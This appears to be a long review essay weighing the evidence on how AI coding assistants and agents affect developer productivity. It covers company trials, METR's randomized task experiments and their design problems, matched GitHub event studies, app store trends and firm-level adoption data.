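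The abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports larger gains for less experienced developers as a finding, but neither of the differences behind this claim is statistically significant. The evidence for a difference in use is stronger. By the end of the study, 81.6% of newer staff had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving staff, and newer staff were more likely to keep using it. This complicates the comparison of gains, because the analysis counts people as users from the day they first try Copilot, even if they soon give it up. If more of the longer-serving staff gave it up, their group's estimated gain would be smaller than the gain among those who kept using it.

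In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) followed 1,219 programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, after it introduced its own coding model, CodeFuse, in September 2023. They compared 335 programmers in two departments that received CodeFuse with 884 in departments that had not been told about it. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the study as a working paper.

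The paper calls this a field experiment, but the tool was not randomly assigned, and Gambacorta called it a "quasi-experiment" in a talk. The researchers matched programmers with similar experience, job level and past output, then used difference-in-differences. Matching cannot remove the effects of other events in the two departments that autumn, such as a new project that needed a lot of code.

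The researchers estimate that CodeFuse raised the number of lines of code by 55%. The rise was 67% among programmers with up to a year of experience, and positive but not statistically significant for everyone else. These percentages are approximate because the researchers read differences between logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Before matching, the difference between the two groups' average logarithms grew by 0.53, which corresponds to a rise of about 70%.

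Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the weaker result for experienced programmers mainly to their lower use of CodeFuse. Programmers with less than two years of experience made about 900 requests each over eight weeks, while those with more than five years made about 450. Both groups accepted between 15% and 20% of the suggestions, so experienced programmers may have found CodeFuse about as useful when they used it. However, they may also have used it mainly when it was most likely to work.

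"Senior" means different things in the two studies. A programmer with 18 months of experience counts as senior in the Ant Group study, but a developer with 18 months of service would be among the newer half at Microsoft. Lines of code are also a weak measure of useful work, particularly when a model can produce them so easily. Gambacorta and colleagues found that accepted suggestions directly accounted for only 11 to 18 percentage points of the 55% rise. They attributed the rest to time saved, which they did not measure.

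Together, the studies suggest that newer developers used autocomplete more and, more weakly, that they gained more from it. There is little reason to assume the same of agents, which require people to divide up work and judge long changes. Two studies of voluntary adoption that include agents point to a different pattern. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains among junior engineers and senior managers at Microsoft than among those in between. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found similar gains at all levels of seniority in another software company.

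### The missing trials of agents

None of the company trials above tested an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cited three papers in their review of experiments that randomly assigned AI to developers in their normal work. All three were about Copilot in its early years, and two were by Cui's team. Companies may have run trials of agents without publishing them. Their published findings on agents so far come largely from developers who chose to use them. Microsoft, for example, estimated that engineers who took up command-line agents merged 24% more pull requests.

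In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered in 2026, Bennett and colleagues plan to give developers different levels of AI and test whether expertise increases the benefit. They will measure six components of expertise, including coding knowledge, working memory and experience with AI. The same models will attempt every task without human help, which should show how much the developers add. Despite the title, participants will do set tasks on a single day, so the experiment resembles a laboratory study more than the trials at Microsoft and Accenture.

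Companies now find it hard to run a proper trial. Microsoft's control group would not wait for autocomplete in early 2023, and developers who already rely on agents are likely to object more strongly to losing them. A company could avoid taking agents away from anyone by giving everyone access and randomly choosing who receives training or reminders. If the training changed how much people used agents, the calculation for offers and use would still apply, again assuming that the training affects output only through that use. A company could also introduce a new agent to one team at a time in random order, as the manufacturer did with Copilot, but with months between the first and last teams.

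### Whether a pull request is a stable unit

Most of these studies of ordinary work count pull requests. Cui and colleagues treat a pull request as a unit of work and argue that a company's conventions keep the scope of pull requests fairly stable, but the unit differs between companies. Before the trials, the average developer completed 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, where changes go into clients' live systems and must pass several stages of review. A gain of 27% at Microsoft therefore means about 12 more pull requests per developer each year, while a gain of 18% at Accenture means about one more.

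Cui and colleagues deal with this by comparing percentage changes within each company. This works only if the assistant does not change the average size of pull requests. The amount of work completed is the number of pull requests multiplied by their average size. If the number rises by 26% but the average size falls by 21%, the total stays about the same. If the average size instead grows by 20%, the total rises by 51%.

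In their results for Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%, which would mean about 7% fewer commits in each pull request. The standard errors are too large to establish this drop, and fewer commits need not mean less code, but the figures don't confirm that pull requests stayed the same size either.

Agents make it harder to assume that pull requests stay about the same size. A developer can ask an agent to fix five small faults separately, producing five pull requests that she would once have combined or never started. She can also ask for a change too large to have attempted by hand. Whether pull requests get smaller or larger may depend on the tool. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests by Copilot's and Cursor's agents altered fewer files than human ones, although the difference for Cursor was negligible. Pull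 requests by Claude's and Codex's agents altered more files than those by other agents. These differences may partly reflect the jobs that people give each agent.

The company that He and colleagues studied had set its engineers a target of doubling merged pull requests, which could have tempted them to split work into smaller pieces. The researchers found that the added pull requests were larger, with a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes. Counting pull requests therefore probably understated the growth in code there, though a larger change is not necessarily more useful.

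A pull request may also be merged without anyone else having judged the work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 public pull requests by developers who used Claude Code. In about half of them, the developer was not publicly listed as the repository's owner, a member or a collaborator. Even so, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Such a merge shows that the developer was satisfied, which is much weaker evidence than a colleague's approval.

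Hua also studied an accidental experiment. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had a lower benchmark score. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. But these developers had been merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the share had little room to rise even if Fable 5 produced better code or tackled harder problems. A company trial of agents could address this by asking reviewers to rate a random sample of changes for size and usefulness, without telling them which group produced each one.

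## Experiments that randomised each developer's own tasks

Company trials count pull requests, whose size may change once developers have an assistant. Laboratory experiments fix the task but usually involve code the developers have never seen. METR, a nonprofit, tried to avoid both problems. It asked developers to list jobs they already planned to do in their own projects, then randomly assigned each job to be done with or without access to AI. Because the jobs were listed before they were assigned, splitting one into smaller pieces afterwards could not inflate the result. METR has run this experiment twice. The first time, AI appeared to slow developers down. The second time, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR stopped trusting the design.

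### A coin flip for every task

Becker and colleagues ran the first experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, their projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. A typical participant had made 1,500 commits to the project and so knew the code extremely well. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks such as bugs to fix and features to add, breaking up any likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on the task. The developers completed 136 tasks on which they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and 110 on which they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete, but could still search the web.

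METR gave developers Cursor subscriptions and a half-hour call that included basic training. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers mainly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of these tasks, which makes the study one of the earliest randomised tests of an interactive agent on real work.

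The developers reported how long they worked before submitting a pull request and how long they spent on changes after a reviewer had commented. Most set tasks leave out the work after review. The developers also recorded their screens for most tasks, which provided a check on the self-reported times. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 25% from the recordings and 24% from the reports.

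To estimate the effect of AI, they fitted this equation to all 246 tasks:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast accounts for the difficulty of the task, and b measures the effect of allowing AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^b − 1. The estimate of b was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

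A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. But random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, where developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 in the other group. Adjusting for these forecasts reduces the estimated slowdown to 19%. Other reasonable versions of the calculation also gave a slowdown, but its size is quite uncertain because the lower end of the main confidence interval is close to zero.

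### Believing in a gain that was not there

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. At the end of the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards thought they had needed about 80, but the measured average was 119. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%, even though METR had told them about the projects and the developers' experience with AI.

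The participants got the direction of the average effect wrong, even though they were experts working on familiar code and had just done the work both with and without an assistant. This is the experiment's most important result for anyone who evaluates assistants by asking their users.

Although the developers badly overestimated how much AI would help, they could roughly rank their tasks by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was worse where they had predicted less. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take also had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

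One participant, Domenic Denicola, described his experience in *METR AI productivity* (2025). He maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he completed 19 tasks for the study over about a month of weekends. When he had many similar tests to write, he made a game of getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible. He found this more fun than writing the tests himself, but in retrospect he did not think it was faster. One test-writing task that he had expected to take an hour took 4 hours and 20 minutes.

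After the experiment, 69% of the participants kept using Cursor. Some may have preferred it because it made the work easier. Becker and colleagues doubt that participants kept using it only because they mistakenly believed it made them faster, since a tool that makes a task less tiring has some value even if the task takes longer.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and used the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They also had somewhat more idle time.

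These figures show that developers spent less time writing code, but the other work they took on used up more time than they saved. To find out why, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

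Two of the five factors concern the setting. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and AI slowed them down more on types of task they had done before. The projects were also large and complex, and several developers complained that AI edited unrelated code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and doing it by hand.

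The AI was also unreliable. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Every developer reported having to modify the AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

A related issue is project knowledge that nobody has written down, and Denicola's account gives an example. In jsdom, each new test should link to the bug it covers. Cursor's agent kept leaving the links out, even though neighbouring folders had plenty of examples. He had to check each batch and refine his prompt. Eventually he could get three or four good tests in a row before the agent went wrong again and he had to restart the session.

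The remaining factor is overoptimism, which explains how the AI could slow developers down so much when they were free not to use it. A developer who thinks an assistant is saving 20% of her time has no reason to stop using it.

Becker and colleagues warn against making too much of any one factor, because many of the comparisons involve small groups of tasks, and with 21 possible explanations some will fit by chance. The six explanations they consider unlikely are also useful, because they include several ways the experiment could have gone wrong. For example, the researchers saw developers use AI on only 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. Developers also left similar numbers of tasks unfinished in the two groups, six with AI and seven without.

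### Objections to the first experiment

Critics' most common objection was that the participants had not learned to use the tool. Although 93% had used chatbots or similar systems, only 44% had used Cursor before. Willison argued soon after publication that benefiting much from AI takes far more practice than people expect, and that the experiment had mainly measured developers who were still learning. He pointed to the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who had worked faster with AI.

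Nate Rush, replying for Becker and colleagues, noted that participants in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and still worked faster with them. Forecasters also knew about the developers' experience and still predicted a large gain. He conceded that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the study provided little evidence about those. He added that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, which would increase the measured gain even if they were no faster with AI than before.

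After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. He had been slower with AI. According to a later footnote in the paper, adding his tasks reduces the estimated gain for the most experienced group from about 25% to roughly zero. This removes the best sign of a learning effect in the data, though two developers are too few to settle whether one exists.

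The blog post *On METR's AI Coding RCT* (2025) takes the objection about practice seriously but notes that participants did not seem to show the improvement one would expect from a steep learning curve during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. A statistician who had advised METR added in the post's discussion that 14 of the 16 rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. Denicola, who had little prior experience with agents, also doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown. He thought agents were easy enough to learn and put more weight on the size of the codebase and the unreliability of the models.

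The sample of sixteen developers is small, but each worked under both conditions, and the 246 tasks give a reasonable estimate of the average effect on this group. The results are much weaker evidence about other developers. When Becker and colleagues allowed for the chance selection of developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. They also state that their participants do not represent most programmers. Three quarters of the participants were slower with AI, but Quentin Anthony, who had the largest speedup, worked 38% faster according to "On METR's AI Coding RCT".

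*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* (2026) tries to estimate how uncertain the effect is for developers outside the study. Another experiment, with other developers and projects, would probably have a different true effect, and a single study cannot show how different. The reanalysis therefore borrows estimates of how much results vary between trials in medicine and economics. It puts the probability that AI slowed developers down on average, across all such settings, at between 66% and 79%. Under one set of assumptions taken from economics, plausible values for that average range from 55% less time to 193% more. The borrowed estimates may not suit software at all, but the experiment is still only weak evidence about developers in general, though it is fairly good evidence about its own participants.

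Other critics said that mature codebases were an unusually hard test for AI. The researchers largely agree. They list familiarity with the code and project size among five likely causes of their result, which they regard as consistent with large gains on new projects. The criticism limits where the result applies more than it challenges the experiment itself, though plenty of commercial software is also old and large, with maintainers who know it well.

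Someone in the discussion of "On METR's AI Coding RCT" suggested that hourly pay had tempted developers to work inefficiently and let the AI run. METR had considered paying per completed task but feared that developers would cut corners or split up the work. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it could cause a slowdown only if AI gave developers more opportunity to dawdle. The recordings show extra idle time with AI, so this may have had a small effect. But Denicola says that being recorded kept him from getting distracted, and developers spent only a small part of their time waiting for output.

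Finally, the models were soon outdated. Most of the work was done in February and March 2025, just as Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its command-line agent. Becker and colleagues had said that better models might speed up the same developers on the same projects, and METR set out to test this next.

### A second experiment, with a different result

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, using newer tools. Some of the new participants' projects were smaller, younger and less mature than those in the first study. The procedure was much the same, but the pay was now $50 an hour.

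| Developers | Number | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant alone. The change from the first experiment is more suggestive. If the results for the original 16 developers and the ten who returned are treated as independent, they differ by somewhat more than chance would usually produce. But only those ten were willing to take part again, and including the other six might have raised or lowered the average.

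The new developers' estimated gain from AI was smaller than the returning group's, 4% against 18%. This is a little surprising, because the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, and they should have gained more if large, mature projects were a main reason for the first slowdown. The two intervals overlap too much for the difference to refute that explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

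METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it based this largely on conversations with them. It did not conclude from the data alone that AI had gone from slowing developers down to helping them slightly, as the table might suggest, and it called its figures "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

### The missing developers and the missing tasks

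By late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code every day, and more of them refused to take part in the experiment because it required them to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants told METR he was torn, because he wanted to help but really liked using AI. If developers refused because they had the most to gain from AI, the average gain among those who stayed would understate the gain for developers overall.

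Developers who did take part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

In an invented example of the effect, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes by hand. With AI, eight would take 95 minutes and two would take 20.

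| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 1,000 minutes | 800 minutes | 20% |
| The eight she submits | 800 minutes | 760 minutes | 5% |
| The two she withholds | 200 minutes | 40 minutes | 80% |

She keeps the last two tasks out of the experiment because she doesn't want to spend 100 minutes on something that AI would do in 20. METR randomly assigns the other eight and finds that AI saves about 5% of her time. That estimate is correct for those eight tasks, and running the experiment on a thousand developers like her would only make it more precise. But across all her work, including the two tasks she held back, AI saves her 20% of her time. Random assignment can't correct for this difference because it only makes the comparison fair among tasks that enter the experiment.

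The lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse, because a developer has less reason to put up with a tedious afternoon at $50 an hour than at $150. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR still thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. But it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the data cannot separate their effects.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of his no-AI tasks. In the first experiment, unfinished tasks had been split almost evenly between the AI and no-AI groups. When developers abandon mainly the no-AI tasks that prove difficult, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. The forecasts correct for difficulty that developers foresaw, but not for unexpected difficulty, which is a common reason for giving up.

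Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose an agent works on one bug for 40 minutes while the developer fixes another. She could honestly count the 40 minutes towards both tasks, but the study would then record 80 minutes of work for 40 minutes of her time. For the first bug, she could instead count only the five minutes she spent instructing the agent and checking its work, but that would understate the time it took if watching the agent slowed her other work. The first experiment mostly avoided this problem because, as Denicola recalls of his own work, he did one task at a time. He thought that running several agents in parallel was the most promising way to save time, and that METR's design could not measure it.

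Some developers also said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests and the amount of documentation, differed between the two conditions. If a repair takes an hour with or without AI, but the AI version comes with better tests, the experiment records no speed gain even though the work may be more valuable. Some developers also chose different tasks now that they had agents. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. The experiment was meant to measure the first or second, depending on when the developers drew up their lists, and could miss much of the third.

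METR considered the refusals and withheld tasks the most serious of these problems and concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. This argument relies on the assumption that the missing tasks would have shown large savings because developers expected them to, and the first experiment had found such expectations to be far too high. However, the first experiment also found that developers could tell which tasks suited AI better. That ability is enough to bias the estimates downward, as METR says, but it does not show that the missing savings were anywhere near as large as the developers expected.

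### An outside look at variation between tasks

METR published its data, so other people could check whether AI saved more time on the tasks where developers expected it to. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), found an average time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

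The direction of the difference fits METR's argument, but its size is much smaller than the developers' forecasts would suggest, although they presumably withheld some of the tasks on which they expected the largest savings. TFD chose the one-hour dividing line after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no interval for either figure. Developers can forecast a saving of an hour only on tasks they expect to take more than an hour, so the split also partly separates long tasks from short ones.

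Developers varied more than tasks did. In a model that allowed each person a separate effect, the largest estimated saving was 25%. TFD used this figure to make a rough guess at how the missing data might change the average. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with high forecasts, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. Under those assumptions, the average saving would be about 20%.

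TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large gain and does not present 20% as a best guess. Nor is 20% an upper limit, because a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it would be a saving of 90%, and the submitted data can't show how common such tasks are. The exercise shows that the true saving could be several times the measured saving of about 6%, even under assumptions no more extreme than what METR observed in its own participants.

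### Designs that might still work

METR listed several ways to continue, including shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay, that would give developers fewer chances to withhold or abandon tasks. Developers are more likely to comply if they have agreed to give up AI for two days rather than for months. But two days may not include much of the slow, awkward work that comes up in an ordinary month.

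Another option is to assign whole developers to work with or without AI. Developers would then not have to guess whether they will be allowed to use AI on a particular task. But even more people would refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI completely. The estimates would also be less precise, because each developer's work with AI would no longer be compared with their own work without it.

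METR also plans to learn from data it does not control. It has since surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, and a study listed in METR's *Notes* uses transcripts of its own staff's sessions with an agent. It also continues to test what agents can do without human help, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These methods don't require anyone to work without AI, so they can't directly measure how long the work would have taken without it.

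The remaining option is to go back to fixed tasks, which developers cannot withhold. An outside proposal, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, would also drop the group that works without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes an unaided person, then time people who use the latest AI. They might estimate, for example, that a simple JavaScript interpreter takes 80 hours to write by hand. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost roughly $10,000.

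The weak point is the estimate of how long the task would take without AI. If the estimate for the interpreter is 80 hours but the true figure is 50, and a developer with AI finishes it in 10, the study reports an eightfold speedup when the real one was fivefold. The same error does not affect a comparison of two models, because the estimate cancels out. If another developer finishes the task in five hours with a second model, that model is twice as fast as the first, whatever the estimate.

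### Comparing one model with another

In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time.

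People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with the older one had reached after the full eight hours. That is a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times or, in the terms used in the earlier experiments, about 45% less time.

This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, because everyone gets a capable assistant. Since the budget counts only active human time, the design should also handle agents that run unattended better than recording start and finish times would. However, the whole result depends on one task. Success at making a script run faster is easy to measure automatically, so an agent can test its own attempts. The pilot's task was also a research problem that METR had set, whereas the earlier experiments used developers' ordinary repairs and features. The ratio may also depend on how much improvement counts as finishing. People with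 Fable 5 might have been three times as fast at finding the first easy improvements and hardly faster at finding the last ones, or the reverse.

Nor does the pilot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Let H be the time a task takes by hand, O the time with the older model and N the time with the newer one. The speed-up that METR originally wanted to know is H/N, which can be split into two parts:

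H/N = (H/O) × (O/N)

The pilot estimates O/N at about 1.8. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, H/O would be 2 and Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. If Opus 4.6 had instead slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's first participants, H/O would be 1/1.19, or 0.84, and Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast as working by hand. The pilot would have produced the same 1.8 in both cases, although the second is hard to believe of a model released a year later.

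A team that already uses Opus 4.6 and is deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 needs O/N and has little use for H. Measuring how much AI has changed the speed of software development requires H/N. Researchers could try to estimate H/N by comparing each model with the one before it and multiplying the results, but the errors would multiply too, and the same tasks would have to suit every model. They would also need to compare an early assistant with no assistant at all, so METR would again have to find developers willing to work without AI.

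## What happened when developers and firms adopted the tools

METR struggled to find developers who would give up AI for half of their tasks, but it is much easier to find developers who have recently started using it. Commits are dated, and companies keep similar records of private work, so researchers can compare a developer's output before and after she adopted an assistant. These studies include many more people than the experiments did, and they cover coding agents as well. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what adopters would have done without them.

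### Comparing changes instead of levels

In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) examined 26,317 commits over two years at NAV IT, which builds software for Norway's welfare administration. The 25 developers who used Copilot were more active than the 14 who did not, but they had also been more active before Copilot was introduced. Their activity rose slightly after they adopted it, but the increase was not statistically significant. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would therefore have credited Copilot with a gap that already existed. However, the study included only 39 developers, so it cannot rule out a useful gain.

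Difference-in-differences removes a gap of this kind by comparing changes:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose adopters go from 10 commits a week to 14, while other developers go from 6 to 7. The adopters' output rises by 4 commits a week, but 1 of those would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 3 commits a week, or 30% of their starting rate.

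The calculation assumes that, without the tool, the adopters' output would have changed as much as everyone else's. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They also have to choose whether to measure that change in commits or as a percentage. The other developers' output rose by one commit, or 17%. If the adopters' output would also have risen by 17%, it would have reached 11.7 commits without the tool, and the estimated effect is 20% instead of 30%.

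Researchers cannot test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before adoption. An event study lines up adopters by the week they adopted and estimates the gap between them and the comparison group in each week before and after. If the gap was steady for months before adoption and then jumped, the tool is a plausible cause.

The timing of adoption can also bias the results. A developer who starts a new project on Monday may install an agent that day because of the project, but she would have written a lot of code that month anyway. A matched event study tries to correct for this by pairing each adopter with someone who had a similar record and was also busy at the time. It assumes that the match's later output shows what the adopter would have done without the tool, which can be wrong if she had plans that the records don't show.

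### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used matched event studies to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to the paper's disclosure, Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The two had also worked on the company trials of Copilot that Cui and colleagues analysed.

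The researchers dated adoption differently for each kind of tool. For autocomplete, they used Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when Copilot had no other AI feature. For Copilot's interactive agent, they used the date of each developer's first use in Microsoft's records. For Claude Code, they used the date a developer first saved changes to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent. For autonomous agents, they used the marks these agents leave on pull requests.

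Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date one year earlier and had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. They chose the earlier year because many developers who show no public sign of AI use may be using it privately. They also worried that people who still avoided AI might be less active in other ways. The drawback is that the tool's estimated effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years.

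Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, autocomplete users made 36% more commits than expected from their partners' records. For interactive agents, the increase was 109%. Autonomous agents added commits of their own equal to another 34% of the developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues add these figures and round the totals to get their headline increases of 40% for autocomplete, 140% for autocomplete plus interactive agents, and 180% for all three. The 180% does not describe any one group of developers, because the autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

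To find out how much of this was due to developers adopting tools at busy times, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines). Commits rose sharply after people adopted either one, but the rise soon faded to no clear effect for GitHub Pro and 23% for Docker. Docker may itself help developers, so the bias is probably less than 23%. Even if the bias were the full 23%, and just as large in the estimate for interactive agents, the agents would still have raised commits by more than 80%.

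Demirer and colleagues describe the GitHub study's autocomplete results as consistent with the randomised trials, but the match isn't close. The trials found a 14% rise in commits and a 26% rise in pull requests, while the GitHub study found rises of 36% and 11%. The trials' intervals are wide enough that the results don't greatly conflict, but the agreement is less reassuring than it first appears.

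### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the same developers' output at six stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program).

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
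| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 |

The increase shrinks at almost every stage. The main exception is that autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests more than the number of commits, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves. They can't publish a release, so the last figure combines only autocomplete and interactive agents.

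The top row probably makes the decline look steeper than it is, because agents tend to write longer code than people do. Commits are a fairer starting point, but for interactive agents the increase still shrinks from 109% for commits to 20% for releases.

Some of that decline may come from the way releases are counted. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues needed developers who had published at least one release in the weeks before adoption, which left only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. These developers are probably busier than average, and busier developers' commits rose by a smaller percentage. However, the researchers report a decline at all levels of earlier activity, so the counting method is unlikely to be the main cause.

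A second problem, harder to dismiss, is that the number of releases can understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will still publish 12 a year with an agent, even if each one contains twice as many improvements. Releases also come some time after the code is written, and the estimated effect on releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks instead of jumping at adoption.

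The estimates also vary by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but by about 1% among users of Copilot's interactive agent and not at all among users of OpenAI's Codex. The last two estimates are imprecise, and the tools may attract different kinds of developers.

### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether more software was reaching the public. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, new apps recovered after a long decline, from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

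Total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers totaled the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found flat or falling totals in all three stores where they could measure use. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

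Demirer and colleagues go too far when they use these figures to rule out the main ways the extra apps might have benefited users, including by helping people find niche apps that suited them better. When the share of iPhone apps that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach it stays the same if Apple receives 50% more new apps, and rises if it receives more than that. For example, 21% of 40,000 apps and 14% of 60,000 apps are both 8,400. The number of apps that found at least a small audience may therefore have held steady or grown.

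The flat totals are better evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new software. The researchers acknowledge that the totals don't show whether the new apps are worse or people have no more time for apps than before. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for a good deal of professional programming.

### Adoption by whole firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work that never appears on public GitHub. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and cover about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records include code, meetings, use of AI tools and issues in Jira, a task tracker.

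Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the study could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not yet done so, using a staggered difference-in-differences design. This design assumes that early adopters, late adopters and firms that never adopted would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended heavily on how long each firm's security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which has little to do with how fast the firm was growing. Their argument is convincing for two firms that chose a tool at the same time and got approval six months apart, but less so if one firm chose earlier because it was about to expand.

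After firms adopted AI assistants that suggest code or answer questions, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

The number of resolved issues did not rise significantly with either kind of tool. Resolved issues measure finished work better than pull requests do, because an issue counts as resolved only when its code is in live use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, but a smaller rise that would still be valuable, such as 8%, is compatible with the data. Chen and Stratton have therefore shown that output grew considerably less than the amount of code, but they have not shown that agents left output unchanged.

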